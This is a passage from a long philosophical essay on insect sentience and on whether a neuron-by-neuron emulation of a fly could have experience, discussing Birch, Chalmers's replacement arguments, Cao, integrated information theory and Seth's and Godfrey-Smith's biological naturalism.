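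A short-lived memory that new signals can overwrite would explain this without experience. People can even hold in memory a cue they never consciously saw. The flies also didn't have to time their response, whereas people have to blink just before the puff. Even so, the experiment is among the better markers of experience, because flies treated two similar tasks differently, and only one of those tasks seems to need awareness in humans.

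The best-known test of trade-offs used bumblebees. Gibbons and colleagues let them choose between colour-coded feeders that differed in temperature and in the sweetness of their sugar water. The bees usually avoided the hot feeders but accepted more heat when the sugar water was sweeter. They used the colours they had learned to choose a feeder before landing, so Chittka Lab concludes that the trade-off took place in the brain and wasn't a reflex to heat on the feet.

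A bee could do this by storing one number for each colour, adding to it for sugar, subtracting for heat, and flying to the colour with the highest number. This would explain all of the choices, but not everything else bees do, such as repeatedly rolling small balls with no reward. A critic could explain that separately, but the more separate explanations a critic needs, the more attractive a single explanation in terms of feeling becomes. The marker method is supposed to work this way, although feeling is only a simpler explanation if it would produce all these behaviours, and nobody knows how it would.

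### The worm

*C. elegans* has nociceptors and can learn. Morphine weakens its withdrawal from heat, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, reverses the effect. The worm also seems to make trade-offs, since it will cross a barrier that dries out its body to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has argued that the worm meets many of the eight criteria.

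Birch disagrees about all but the first. He points out that researchers have mapped the mechanism behind the worm's trade-off and found it very simple. Hunger inhibits the neuron that detects the danger of drying out, probably through a single connection, so a hungry worm becomes less sensitive to that danger. The worm doesn't have to represent the food and the danger and weigh them against each other. A bee choosing between coloured feeders acts on rewards and threats that it can't currently sense, but Birch, like Klein and Barron, sees no sign that the worm does this. The opioid effect doesn't require feeling either, because a drug can block a signal before it reaches any centre that might produce feeling.

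The same reasoning weakens some of the evidence from flies. Hungry flies are less likely than full ones to jump away from extreme heat. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger makes no difference to them, so the effect depends on the brain. Even so, hunger might simply turn down the response to heat, as it does in the worm. To match the bee experiment, researchers would have to make flies choose in advance between a hot place with good food and a cool place with worse food.

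Birch doesn't rule out feeling in the worm, because no theory of consciousness is good enough to show that 302 neurons are too few. But he sees no evidence that the worm's behaviour depends on anything more complex than reflexes that operate unconsciously in people.

### Candidates and sceptics

In 2024 Birch turned these judgements into categories. A "sentience candidate" is an animal or other system that is likely enough to be sentient, on a realistic view, that it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility in decisions that affect it. There must also be enough evidence to work out what might harm the system and what precautions would help. An "investigation priority" does not meet these conditions, but more research might change its status, and human activity affects it in ways that could matter if its status changed.

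Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates, and nematodes and insect larvae as investigation priorities. He thinks the evidence is already sufficient for bees and fruit flies. He includes the other adult insects, though most are untested, because they share the central complex and because he thinks it would be inconsistent to generalise across fishes but not insects. He admits that this is a judgement call and that another panel might reasonably count only bees and fruit flies.

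Birch helped to organise the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024. Its signatories see at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They think it irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect an animal. The declaration shows that many experts share Birch's view of insects, but it adds no new evidence and doesn't mention nematodes.

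Adamo (2019), by contrast, considers insect pain unlikely. She finds little sign in insects of the coordinated networks that seem important for pain in humans. She also argues that even a modest experience of pain would take some neurons, and that it is unclear what an insect would gain from them, since relatively simple artificial circuits can produce adaptive behaviour without experience. This second argument holds only if experience needs extra neurons. If Klein and Barron are right, it doesn't, because experience comes with the system that an insect already uses to choose its actions.

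Chittka and colleagues reply that if insects can learn, pay attention and avoid danger without experience, it is hard to explain why humans need experience to do the same. This weakens the sceptics' case somewhat, but humans might do these things differently, or experience might have no function of its own.

Adamo and Birch disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Adamo says that insect pain is unlikely, and Birch says that insect sentience is a realistic possibility. Someone who put the probability at 10% could accept both claims and still think that a laboratory should anaesthetise its flies before cutting off their legs.

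## Would copying the computations copy the experience?

All the evidence that flies feel anything comes from living flies. It is relevant to a simulated fly only if experience depends on something a program can share. Computational functionalists think experience does depend on such a thing, because in their view performing the right computations is enough for experience.

Whether a system performs a computation depends on how its parts affect one another. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a system's "functional organization" by listing its parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules for how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. In a fly, the parts could be neurons and the states could be voltages. A program has the same organisation if it contains a counterpart for every neuron and the counterparts affect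 one another by the same rules.

The rules also have to cover what would happen in other circumstances. If a screen replayed a film of every neuron in a fly tasting sugar, it would go through the right states in the right order. But the film would play the same way if the sugar were replaced with something bitter, so the screen isn't performing the fly's computation. Without this requirement, a rock might count as performing a fly's computations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any physical object could count as running any program of a certain simple kind, and Chalmers uses the requirement to answer him in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*.

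Chalmers holds that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain and in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experiences. On this view, a faithful emulation of an insect has whatever experience the insect has, and has none if the insect has none.

An older rival to functionalism identifies each kind of experience with a particular kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike a human's can't share human sensations. That would exclude computers, and it might well exclude insects too. People who think a fly can feel something like human pain therefore have a reason to prefer functionalism.

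### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

Chalmers's main argument for his principle is a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's brain with chips. The same operation is easy to imagine for a fly.

The surgeons begin by replacing one of the fly's roughly 160,000 neurons with a chip. The chip detects the chemicals that reach it, calculates how the old neuron would have responded, and releases the chemicals that neuron would have released. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate through a digital link instead of chemicals. They continue until no neurons remain, and replace the glia too if those also affect what the fly does. Throughout, the fly extends its proboscis to sugar, grooms off dust and flees from shadows just as it would have without the surgery.

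If sugar tasted sweet to the original fly and the fly made of chips feels nothing, the sweetness must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually.

If the fly's experience disappeared all at once, then replacing a single neuron with a chip ended it. The surgeons could turn the experience off and on by swapping that neuron and chip back and forth. They could also replace the neuron's parts in smaller and smaller steps, until exchanging a few molecules was enough to end the experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump and any particular stopping point would be arbitrary.

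Chalmers argues against gradual fading by imagining Joe, who is watching a basketball game after surgeons have replaced about half of his neurons with chips. The players' bright red shirts now look pale pink to him, and the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But the chips do exactly what his neurons did, so Joe still exclaims about the vivid colours. He also believes they are vivid, if a belief is defined by the part it plays in someone's thinking. Joe is sane and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all, and that a brain made entirely of chips would feel the same as the original.

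This reasoning doesn't work for a fly. Chalmers says that beings "with the appropriate conceptual sophistication" can form reasonable judgements about their own experiences, and there is no sign that flies form any. If sugar tasted only half as sweet to a fly with half its neurons replaced, the fly would still drink just as eagerly, but it wouldn't be mistaken about anything, because it has no opinion about how sweet sugar tastes.

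Fading would still be odd in a fly, since the taste would weaken while its usual effects stayed the same, but it would be much less odd than in Joe's case. People do many things without feeling how they do them. Birch gives the example of holding a cup, when the hand constantly makes small changes to its grip without the person noticing. If unfelt processes can control a hand that precisely, perhaps they could also keep a fly drinking.

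The case against sudden disappearance holds up better because it doesn't depend on reports or judgements, but it is weaker for a fly than for Joe. It would be astonishing if one chip could end Joe's experience of a stadium full of colour and noise. However, Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers seems to allow one small replacement to end an experience that is already very faint. If a fly's experience is faint from the start, one small replacement could end it too.

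In Chalmers's second argument, the surgeons install a chip copy beside a working circuit, with a switch between them. If the chip produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red, without the person noticing. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading, though Mogensen reports that Chalmers later came to regard the fading argument as the stronger one. The second argument doesn't help with flies either, because it assumes that someone who is paying attention can notice a large change in experience, and nobody knows whether flies can notice their experiences at all.

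The best argument for flies is indirect. If the arguments about people succeed, human experience depends on the brain's organisation and not on its material. It would then be strange if a fly's experience depended on the material, because fly and human neurons are both cells that signal with voltages and chemicals. This generalisation is reasonable, but it has no independent support from flies, so any weakness in the arguments about people also weakens the conclusion about flies.

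Mogensen discusses two such weaknesses. The philosopher Ned Block raised one of them, which concerns the claim that Joe is healthy. Joe's introspection is failing completely, so in an ordinary sense something is wrong with him. Chalmers counts him as healthy because his parts function like the originals, but this assumes that only function matters, which the argument was supposed to establish. Mogensen thinks it may be possible to repair the argument, since Joe's situation seems bizarre however one defines health.

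The other weakness is that experience might neither vanish nor fade. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it is still occurring in brain tissue. For a while there may be no fact about whether Joe is having his original experience, just as there is no fact about which grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Joe then never has a faded experience that he mistakes for a vivid one, and no single chip ends his experience. This reply requires that there may sometimes be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. It also requires treating an experience as a single pattern across the brain that can't be lost piece by piece, which Mogensen considers the weakest part of the reply.

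Performing the operation wouldn't settle the matter, because the chips guarantee that Joe would say nothing had changed, whatever he felt. Chalmers agrees that this wouldn't be proof, though he thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously.

A fly made of chips also differs from existing simulated flies because it has a separate chip for each neuron, whereas an ordinary computer calculates many neurons in turn on the same processor. Chalmers connects the two cases with another series of small steps. First, a tiny worker replaces each neuron. The workers then take over each other's neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single worker does everything. The experience would belong to the whole system of records and not to the worker, just as a processor wouldn't itself taste the sugar. Many people find this absurd, but Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that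 a mass of neurons produces experience. Supporters of integrated information theory reject the conclusion because they think experience depends on the physical structure of the hardware.

### Is experience more like a storm or a sum?

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. He allowed that machines other than brains could have minds if they had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", but he denied that running a program could give a machine those powers. On his view, a simulated fly can't taste virtual sugar, just as it can't digest it.

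The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is still a calculation. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really does add them and get 42. Birch's example of emulation is software that runs Nintendo Game Boy games on a PC. Someone who finishes a game on the emulator has really finished it, even though the PC has none of a Game Boy's parts. Similarly, if a fly's compass neurons calculate which way the fly is facing, an accurate simulation of them calculates a direction too.

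Chalmers proposes that a model reproduces a property, instead of merely representing it, if the property depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. Adding meets this condition. Flying doesn't, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal pattern as one in the air. Digestion doesn't either, because metal parts could interact in the same pattern as a gut without breaking down any food.

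An emulated fly would probably really learn, too. Chalmers separates mental properties that consist in what a system does, such as learning and perceiving, from those that consist in how something feels. If an emulated fly changes its response to a smell after punishment, in the same way and for the same reasons as a living fly, it is hard to see what more real learning would require. The storm objection is therefore weak against artificial memory or choice, but much stronger against artificial experience, because experience might involve more than what the system does.

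The comparisons with wetness and addition don't settle whether experience depends on a particular material. Wetness clearly needs water and addition doesn't, but nobody has an equally clear idea of what experiencing a sweet taste needs. Chalmers points out that a hurricane involves wind and air by definition, while the idea of a mind doesn't specify a material. He is right, but people also had the idea of water long before anyone discovered its composition. Experience could likewise turn out to need a particular material, even though our idea of it doesn't specify one.

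The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that copying the computations may not copy the experience. *The causal topography of cognition* (Harnad, 2012) compares the mind to a furnace, which a computer can simulate without warming a real house. He thinks people are tempted to treat minds differently only because nobody except the thinker can observe the thinking. Anyone can check that the house is still cold, but nobody can check whether sugar tastes of anything to a simulated fly. This makes functionalism hard to refute, but it isn't evidence that functionalism is false.

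### How closely must a copy match?

A functionalist still has to say how detailed the copy must be. Chalmers notes that one could describe a brain as just two parts, its left and right halves, each either active or quiet. Two lamps wired together could have the same organisation, but few people would think the lamps feel anything. He therefore requires enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, and that a coarser level might be too.

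The main options for a fly are:

| What a copy must match | What would qualify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Anything that would respond as the fly's brain does | Includes a giant table of responses |
| Whole brain systems | A program with a working compass, needs, memory and choice of action | Some very simple machines may also qualify |
| Neurons and their signals | An emulation in which each neuron responds as the original would | Requires signals and strengths that a connectome omits |
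| Processes inside neurons and glia | A far more detailed emulation | Excludes every present model |

"Large-scale computational functionalism" is Birch's name for the view that the general types of computation are enough for experience, even if the details differ. On this view, errors in a simulated fly's synapses wouldn't matter as long as its main systems still performed their functions, and the missing neuropeptides would matter only if one of those systems depended on them. It is the most favourable to simulated insects of the versions of functionalism in which the brain's internal workings matter.

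It also favours much simpler things, as in Cruse and Schilling's objection about robots. If described coarsely enough, a program that chooses a robot's direction from three stored numbers (its heading, its battery level and the remembered value of a place) might qualify too. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block uses "liberalism" for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them.

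Birch mentions a way to check a theory for this problem, the "Roomba test", which a researcher called Crosby named after the robot vacuum cleaner. The test is to ask whether someone could build a minimal machine that meets the theory's conditions. If not, the theory is too vague. If so, its supporters have to decide whether the machine is conscious or the conditions are too weak.

Supporters can respond by adding conditions. Global workspace theory, for example, requires more than sending information to many places. Systems for sensing, movement, memory and evaluation have to compete for access to the workspace, which then broadcasts the winning information back to them. Birch and other researchers used these details to question a claim that Perceiver, a neural network from DeepMind, had a workspace. But a simulated fly would also have to meet every condition added to exclude simple machines.

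Some philosophers and scientists accept the liberal result. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the view that only a brain's inputs and outputs matter. The standard test of such views is Block's "Blockhead", an imagined machine that looks up every response in a vast table. A fly with just ten on-off sensors, updated every 15 milliseconds, could receive about $2^{670}$, or $5 \times 10^{201}$, different sequences of input in one second. Nobody could build a table that large, but if inputs and outputs are all that matter, a fly controlled by one would have the experiences of a real fly. A connectome would then be relevant to experience only because it helps get the behaviour right.

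Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, are similarly open-minded about what might be sentient, and ask whether single cells could be. They point to slime moulds and other organisms without neurons that learn and make decisions. These organisms are good evidence that learning doesn't need a brain, but much weaker evidence that experience doesn't, because, as Rouleau and Levin say, nobody can measure experience directly.

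One way to choose a less arbitrary grain is to ask whether a level of description leaves out anything that affects what happens next at that level. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* uses neurons as an example. If a description records only which neurons are firing, then that information should be enough to predict which will fire next. In the notation of Sandberg and Bostrom, let $f$ take the fly's full state and its input $I$ to the next state. Let $h$ be a summary that discards some of the detail. The summary passes if, for any two full states $x$ and $y$ and any input,

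$$h(x) = h(y) \quad\text{implies}\quad h(f(I,x)) = h(f(I,y)).$$

If two flies have the same summary and receive the same input, their summaries must still match a moment later.

Even in Shiu's simple model, a list of which neurons are firing isn't enough to predict what happens next. A neuron at −52 millivolts and one at −46 are both silent, but a small input will push only the second over the threshold of −45. The list would also have to include each neuron's voltage and the inputs still acting on it. Even that wouldn't be enough for a living fly, because a hungry fly and a full one could have the same voltages when they touched sugar but different ones soon afterwards.

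Passing the test would show that the description contains everything relevant to its own future, but not that it contains everything relevant to experience, which the post treats as a separate condition.

The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks that most people underestimate how much detail is relevant even to function. In a brain, according to Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, signalling and metabolism are so entangled that few other materials could do the same work. A chip that passed on a neuron's spikes at the right moments would fall well short:

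- A neuron changes itself as it works, which alters how it will respond later, so a replacement has to change in the same way.
- The working unit may be a single branch of a neuron, which can release transmitter without affecting the rest of the cell. The worm's RIA neurons, which combine smell and head position within one axon, are a similar case.
- Some signals, such as nitric oxide, spread without passing through a synapse.
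- Astrocytes, a type of glia, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses and movement guided by chemicals.

Cao uses colour to illustrate how a function can limit which materials could perform it, even if no material is special in itself. A brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

Cao's objection differs from Searle's. It is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation always brings the same experience, but Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could have the same organisation. Pelczar draws a similar contrast with Block, who thinks that biology may contribute something to experience besides its function. If Cao is right, the surgeons could never make the chips that Chalmers imagines.

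Software avoids one of the difficulties, because a simulated neuron needs only a simulated chemical, but the program still has to compute what that chemical does. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. If a copy of a fly has to include such processes throughout the brain, no existing model comes close, and it's unclear whether any ever will.

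Experience may not need all of this detail. A living brain constantly replaces its molecules, so if a copy had to match every one of them, even the same fly's brain would soon no longer count as a match. Cao quotes Chirimuuta's suggestion that the patterns that matter may lie at a middle level, like the shape of a tornado, which persists while the air moves through it. Chalmers adds that brains are noisy, so their workings can't depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. Cao also allows that a copy meant to match a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds might leave out much of the brain's capacity to change, and is more optimistic about copying narrow abilities than whole minds. Perhaps a program could share a fly's brief experience of tasting sugar without being able to remember it as the fly can.

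How much detail must match also affects the case for experience in the fly itself, because Klein and Barron compare insect and vertebrate brains only at the level of whole systems. If a likeness that loose is enough for experience, a fairly rough simulation of a fly might have experience too. If experience requires a much closer match, the likeness between a fly and a mammal may be too loose to show that the fly feels anything.

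One possible compromise is that coarse organisation determines whether a system feels anything, while finer detail determines what it feels. A rough copy of a fly might then have some experience, but not the same experience as a fly. Chalmers's principle, that a copy would feel exactly as the original does, covers only close copies.

### Birch's view of emulated insects

Birch offers a way to make decisions without first settling what level of detail a copy needs. He considers a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect that moves around in a virtual world or a robot body. If it behaves in the ways that made the insect a sentience candidate, he argues, it must be a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour. But he thinks there is a realistic possibility that reproducing everything the behaviour requires would also reproduce sentience,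 and that people shouldn't risk ignoring it.

The emulation could still be less likely to be sentient than the insect. Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he considers sentience more probable in the animal, as one would expect from anyone who doubts functionalism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that flies are sentient and, if they are, a 30% chance that a faithful emulation would be too. The emulation's chance of being sentient is then 9%, ignoring the possibility that it is sentient but flies aren't. Whether 9% counts as a realistic possibility is a matter of judgement, so someone could agree with Birch about flies but not about their emulations.

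Birch's standard requires a faithful copy and the right behaviour, and the behaviour has to arise in the right way. Designers who know which signs people look for can produce those signs without the underlying capacity, which Birch calls the "gaming problem". If a programmer writes a rule that makes a virtual fly rub an injured leg, the rubbing is no evidence of pain. Birch contrasts this with virtual insects that evolve over thousands of generations and begin to tend their wounds, though nobody programmed them to and they have never encountered a real insect. He would treat those as sentience candidates even though they copy no animal's brain. An emulation's behaviour counts as evidence only if it comes from the copied nervous system and not from an added controller.

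A complete emulation of *C. elegans* wouldn't be a candidate under Birch's standard, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority.

Birch thinks brain emulation could eventually replace many experiments on living animals, since researchers could alter an emulated brain very precisely without injuring a real one. But they could also run painful experiments on emulations without limit, so he wants rules similar to those for animal research rather than a ban. He expects it to be hard to persuade people that this matters, because a virtual insect will never pass a test that relies on language, and people have dismissed the possibility of feeling in real insects for decades.

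## Could experience depend on living tissue or hardware that software lacks?

A program might copy everything a fly's neurons do and still feel nothing. Two groups of researchers have given reasons to expect this. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think experience depends on how a machine's physical parts act on one another, so the same program could come with experience on one machine and without it on another. Biological naturalists tie experience to something living things do, such as keeping themselves alive or producing electrical rhythms across the brain. IIT doesn't require life, and *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties IIT relies on as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

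### What integrated information theory measures

IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from features that its supporters think every experience has. One is that an experience is a single whole, so a person doesn't experience the left half of a scene separately from the right half. Supporters then infer what a physical system would need to have matching features. For wholeness, they think its parts must affect one another so that dividing the system would change how it affects itself.

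Suppose two lamps are wired together, and every second each lamp takes on the state the other one just had. If the first is on and the second is off, a second later the first will certainly be off and the second on. Now cut the wire from the first lamp to the second, so that the second switches at random. The pair reaches the right state only half the time. In simplified form, the loss from a cut $\theta$ is

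$$\varphi(\theta) = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p_\theta}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state with the wires intact and $p_\theta$ is its probability after the cut. Here the loss is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 bit, and cutting the other wire costs the same. The theory scores a system by its weakest point, the cut that does least damage for its size, and repeats the calculation for past states. Every cut costs something, so the two lamps form one whole.

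A small computer could reproduce the lamps' behaviour exactly. It would keep their two states in memory and, at each tick of a clock, look up the next pair in a stored table and write it back. The clock affects the memory, but no connections run from the memory to the clock, so "cutting" them changes nothing. So $p_\theta$ equals $p$, the logarithm is zero, and the computer as a whole scores zero.

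Parts of the computer might still score above zero by themselves. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) checked this for a larger example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, also described in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025). They used a computer of 117 units, including a clock, memory registers and a stored program, to simulate a target network of four on-off units. The computer took eight steps to calculate one step of the target. The four target units formed a single whole, but the computer scored zero and split into 24 small clusters. A second target with different wiring had a very different structure from the first, but the computer's structure stayed much the same when simulating it. The researchers argue that a larger computer of this design would fragment in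 the same way, however complicated the system it simulated.

The theory uses a second number, $\Phi$, to measure how much experience a whole has. $\Phi$ adds up the causes and effects that the whole's subsets of units have within it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 version, describes three networks of three units that could each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth gate. The first network has a $\Phi$ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third isn't a whole, because signals run from one unit to the other two and never back. All three networks pass through eight corresponding states in the same order, so each is an emulation of the others by Sandberg and Bostrom's mathematical definition. If IIT is right, even a perfect emulation in that sense needn't preserve experience.

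Chalmers could accept that the three coin counters differ, because his principle compares how individual parts affect one another. His disagreement with IIT is over the 117-unit computer. It has a counterpart for each of the four target units, and every eight steps those counterparts change as the originals do. A functionalist would say this is the same organisation running more slowly. IIT allows a group of parts, taken over several steps, to count as one unit, but only if the group is itself an integrated whole. Marshall's team found that the groups that qualify in the computer don't match the units it simulates.

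### A fly's brain, a processor and a brain-like chip

IIT implies that a living fly probably has some experience. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) expect experience to be widespread among animals and, other things being equal, richer in those with more neurons and connections. They also allow a trace of experience in a circuit made of a light sensor and one memory element. By that standard, *C. elegans* very likely has experience too, although Klein and Barron exclude it from the animals that do, and Birch finds no good evidence that it does.

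Nobody can calculate $\Phi$ for a fly. The calculation has to cover every possible state of the brain, and 140,000 on-off neurons have $2^{140{,}000}$ states, a number with more than 42,000 digits. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* (2021), Leung, Cohen and colleagues instead estimated the structure of integrated information in real fruit flies and found that it collapsed under anaesthesia. The theory predicts this, but the result is modest support because anaesthesia disrupts many things in a brain, and other theories also predict that communication between neurons will break down.

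Tononi and Koch conclude that a simulation of every neuron and synapse in a human brain would not be conscious as the brain is, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. Their reasoning gives the same answer for a fly connectome run on a standard processor. They would analyse the computer's physical transistors, not the simulated neurons. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, and they suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny wholes. Each of these might have a trace of experience, but none would have a fly's. Adding neuropeptides, a nerve cord or a better body to the program wouldn't change this, because the processor would have the same physical design.

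A neuromorphic chip can have a separate physical circuit for each neuron. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious just as people are. By the same reasoning, a fly built in such chips would have the experience of a fly. *AI and Consciousness* calls IIT potentially more liberal about machines than its best-known rivals, because engineers could deliberately design a machine with a very high $\Phi$.

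These predictions concern chips that nobody has yet analysed. Marshall's team plans to model a neuromorphic computer, which they say might have hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a rich structure that resembles the original's. The label "neuromorphic" doesn't show which result to expect, because some chips sold under that name still use one circuit to calculate many neurons in turn. To have the fly's experiences, the chip would also have to reproduce the fly's causal structure, which the existing maps don't fully record. A chip without the fly's electrical synapses might have experiences, but they would probably differ from the fly's.

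### Can anyone test the theory?

The best-known objection, the unfolding argument, starts from the fact that a larger network without loops can give the same outputs as a network with loops for any limited period. For example, if a neuron feeds its own state back to itself for three steps, a chain of three copies, each passing its state to the next, can give the same output. IIT gives every network without loops a score of zero. But a person with an unfolded brain would still describe vivid experiences, so critics conclude that no experiment based on what people say or do could show that loops matter. Hanson and Walker (2019) raise a similar problem about testing in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*.

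Albantakis (2025) defends integrated information theory (IIT), which she helped to develop, in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She replies that healthy adults know their own experience from the inside, so researchers can rely on their reports, whereas the unfolded brain would give a report without having any experience. She therefore wants to test IIT on ordinary people and then extend it to other systems. This is a reasonable way to treat any theory of consciousness, but flies can't report experience, so what IIT implies about a simulated fly depends entirely on that extension.

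Critics also find it absurd that IIT ascribes experience to very simple circuits. Albantakis answers that under any complete theory, some simplest system will meet the conditions for experience, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid embarrassment would be arbitrary. This is a good answer, and functionalists need a similar one for simple robots, but it doesn't show that IIT ranks simple systems correctly. IIT's calculations give a ring of six units a $\Phi$ of 7.65 and a more elaborate network of six units a $\Phi$ of 11,452. No independent measurement of experience could confirm a difference that large.

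*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against IIT with a thought experiment in which neurons are gradually replaced. Tononi and Koch accept that experience could disappear while a person's reports stayed the same, and even that it could change in a sudden jump of the kind Chalmers finds implausible. They predict that if the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a human brain gradually weakened, one experience would split into two at a particular moment.

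IIT makes some risky predictions about people. A silent neuron should contribute to experience as long as it could fire, but not if a drug has disabled it. Disabling silent neurons should therefore change what someone experiences, and Albantakis says that researchers are already testing this. If the person's experience stayed the same, that would count against the theory. The result is hard to check, however, because the person can't report a change if no other neuron changes its activity. Tononi and Koch also suggest connecting a neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain. The person's experience should change if the circuit becomes part of the brain's main integrated whole, and not otherwise.

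Kanai and Ma (2026) make the functionalist reply more precise in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, building on requirements like Chalmers's. The copied states must make a real difference inside the machine, however an observer describes them, and must respond to interference as the originals would. For instance, if someone raised the stored voltage of one sugar-sensing neuron, the other simulated neurons should respond as they would in the fly. Kanai and Ma don't claim that existing computers meet these conditions. They argue that calling something a simulation doesn't by itself show that it lacks experience, and that anyone who denies it experience must name a relevant structure that it lacks.

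IIT's supporters have named one, so this argument doesn't refute them. It narrows the disagreement to whether experience depends on the physical machine being an indivisible whole, or only on its states affecting one another in the right way.

### Seth's case from life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One of his reasons is that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. A computer can run the same program on a new processor, but a neuron changes as it works, as Cao also notes, and must keep itself alive while it sends signals. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons interacting with metabolism, the chemical processes by which cells obtain energy and rebuild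 themselves. A complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too.

A functionalist could accept this and write a more detailed program. Seth's other reason goes further. He thinks the brain works by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its mistakes, and that its most basic predictions concern the body. Predicting that blood sugar is about to fall, for example, helps an animal prevent it. In his account, emotion and the sense of being a self grow out of this effort to stay alive, which continues down to single cells, and a program that models the effort isn't itself trying to stay alive.

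This would explain why hunger feels bad and isn't merely informative. But it doesn't explain why regulating a body should feel like anything, and a thermostat connected to a weather forecast also uses predictions to keep a room warm. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of living and engineered material and says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

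Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he is open to it in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". Part of the dispute is therefore about which features of life matter for consciousness.

### Godfrey-Smith's case from metabolism and brain rhythms

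In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks that extending the prediction framework beyond perception is "probably a wrong turn". One part of his own view, proposed in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, is that physical processes give rise to living activity, living activity gives rise to simple forms of cognition, and cognition gives rise to experience when it is part of a metabolism. If so, a program that copied only the cognition would lack the metabolism within which cognition produces experience.

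The second part concerns the brain's large-scale activity. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024), Godfrey-Smith ties experience to a combination of signals between neurons and patterns that span much of the nervous system. He explains these patterns in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026). Besides firing spikes, neurons take part in slower electrical rhythms, as charged particles flow back and forth across the membranes of many cells. The spikes and rhythms affect each other. In people, the rhythms differ between sleep, anaesthesia, relaxation and attention.

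Flies have similar rhythms. Van Swinderen's group found that when flies can see several objects, they attend to one before choosing where to move. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell which object a fly was attending to from rhythms in the "beta" range, which is also important in humans. When they activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain, its attention switched to an object it would normally find less interesting, and the beta rhythms changed too.

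Godfrey-Smith acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The rhythms may be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, and simple versions occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious. Grabowska's team manipulated the reward circuit, not the rhythms themselves. When researchers used an electrical device on people's scalps to make a slow rhythm more synchronised, the participants' memory improved. A similar experiment in flies would show whether the rhythms help to direct attention. If disrupting the rhythms in people did not change their attention or reported experience, the hypothesis would be much weaker.

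A functionalist could ask why a programmer shouldn't just add the rhythms. In Shiu's model, that might mean one more term in the equation for each neuron's voltage:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + k\,E_i(t)}{T_{\text{mbr}}}$$

Here $E_i(t)$ is the electrical effect of the surrounding cells, which the program calculates from their activity, and $k$ is how strongly that effect acts on neuron $i$. The simulated spikes and the rhythm would then affect each other.

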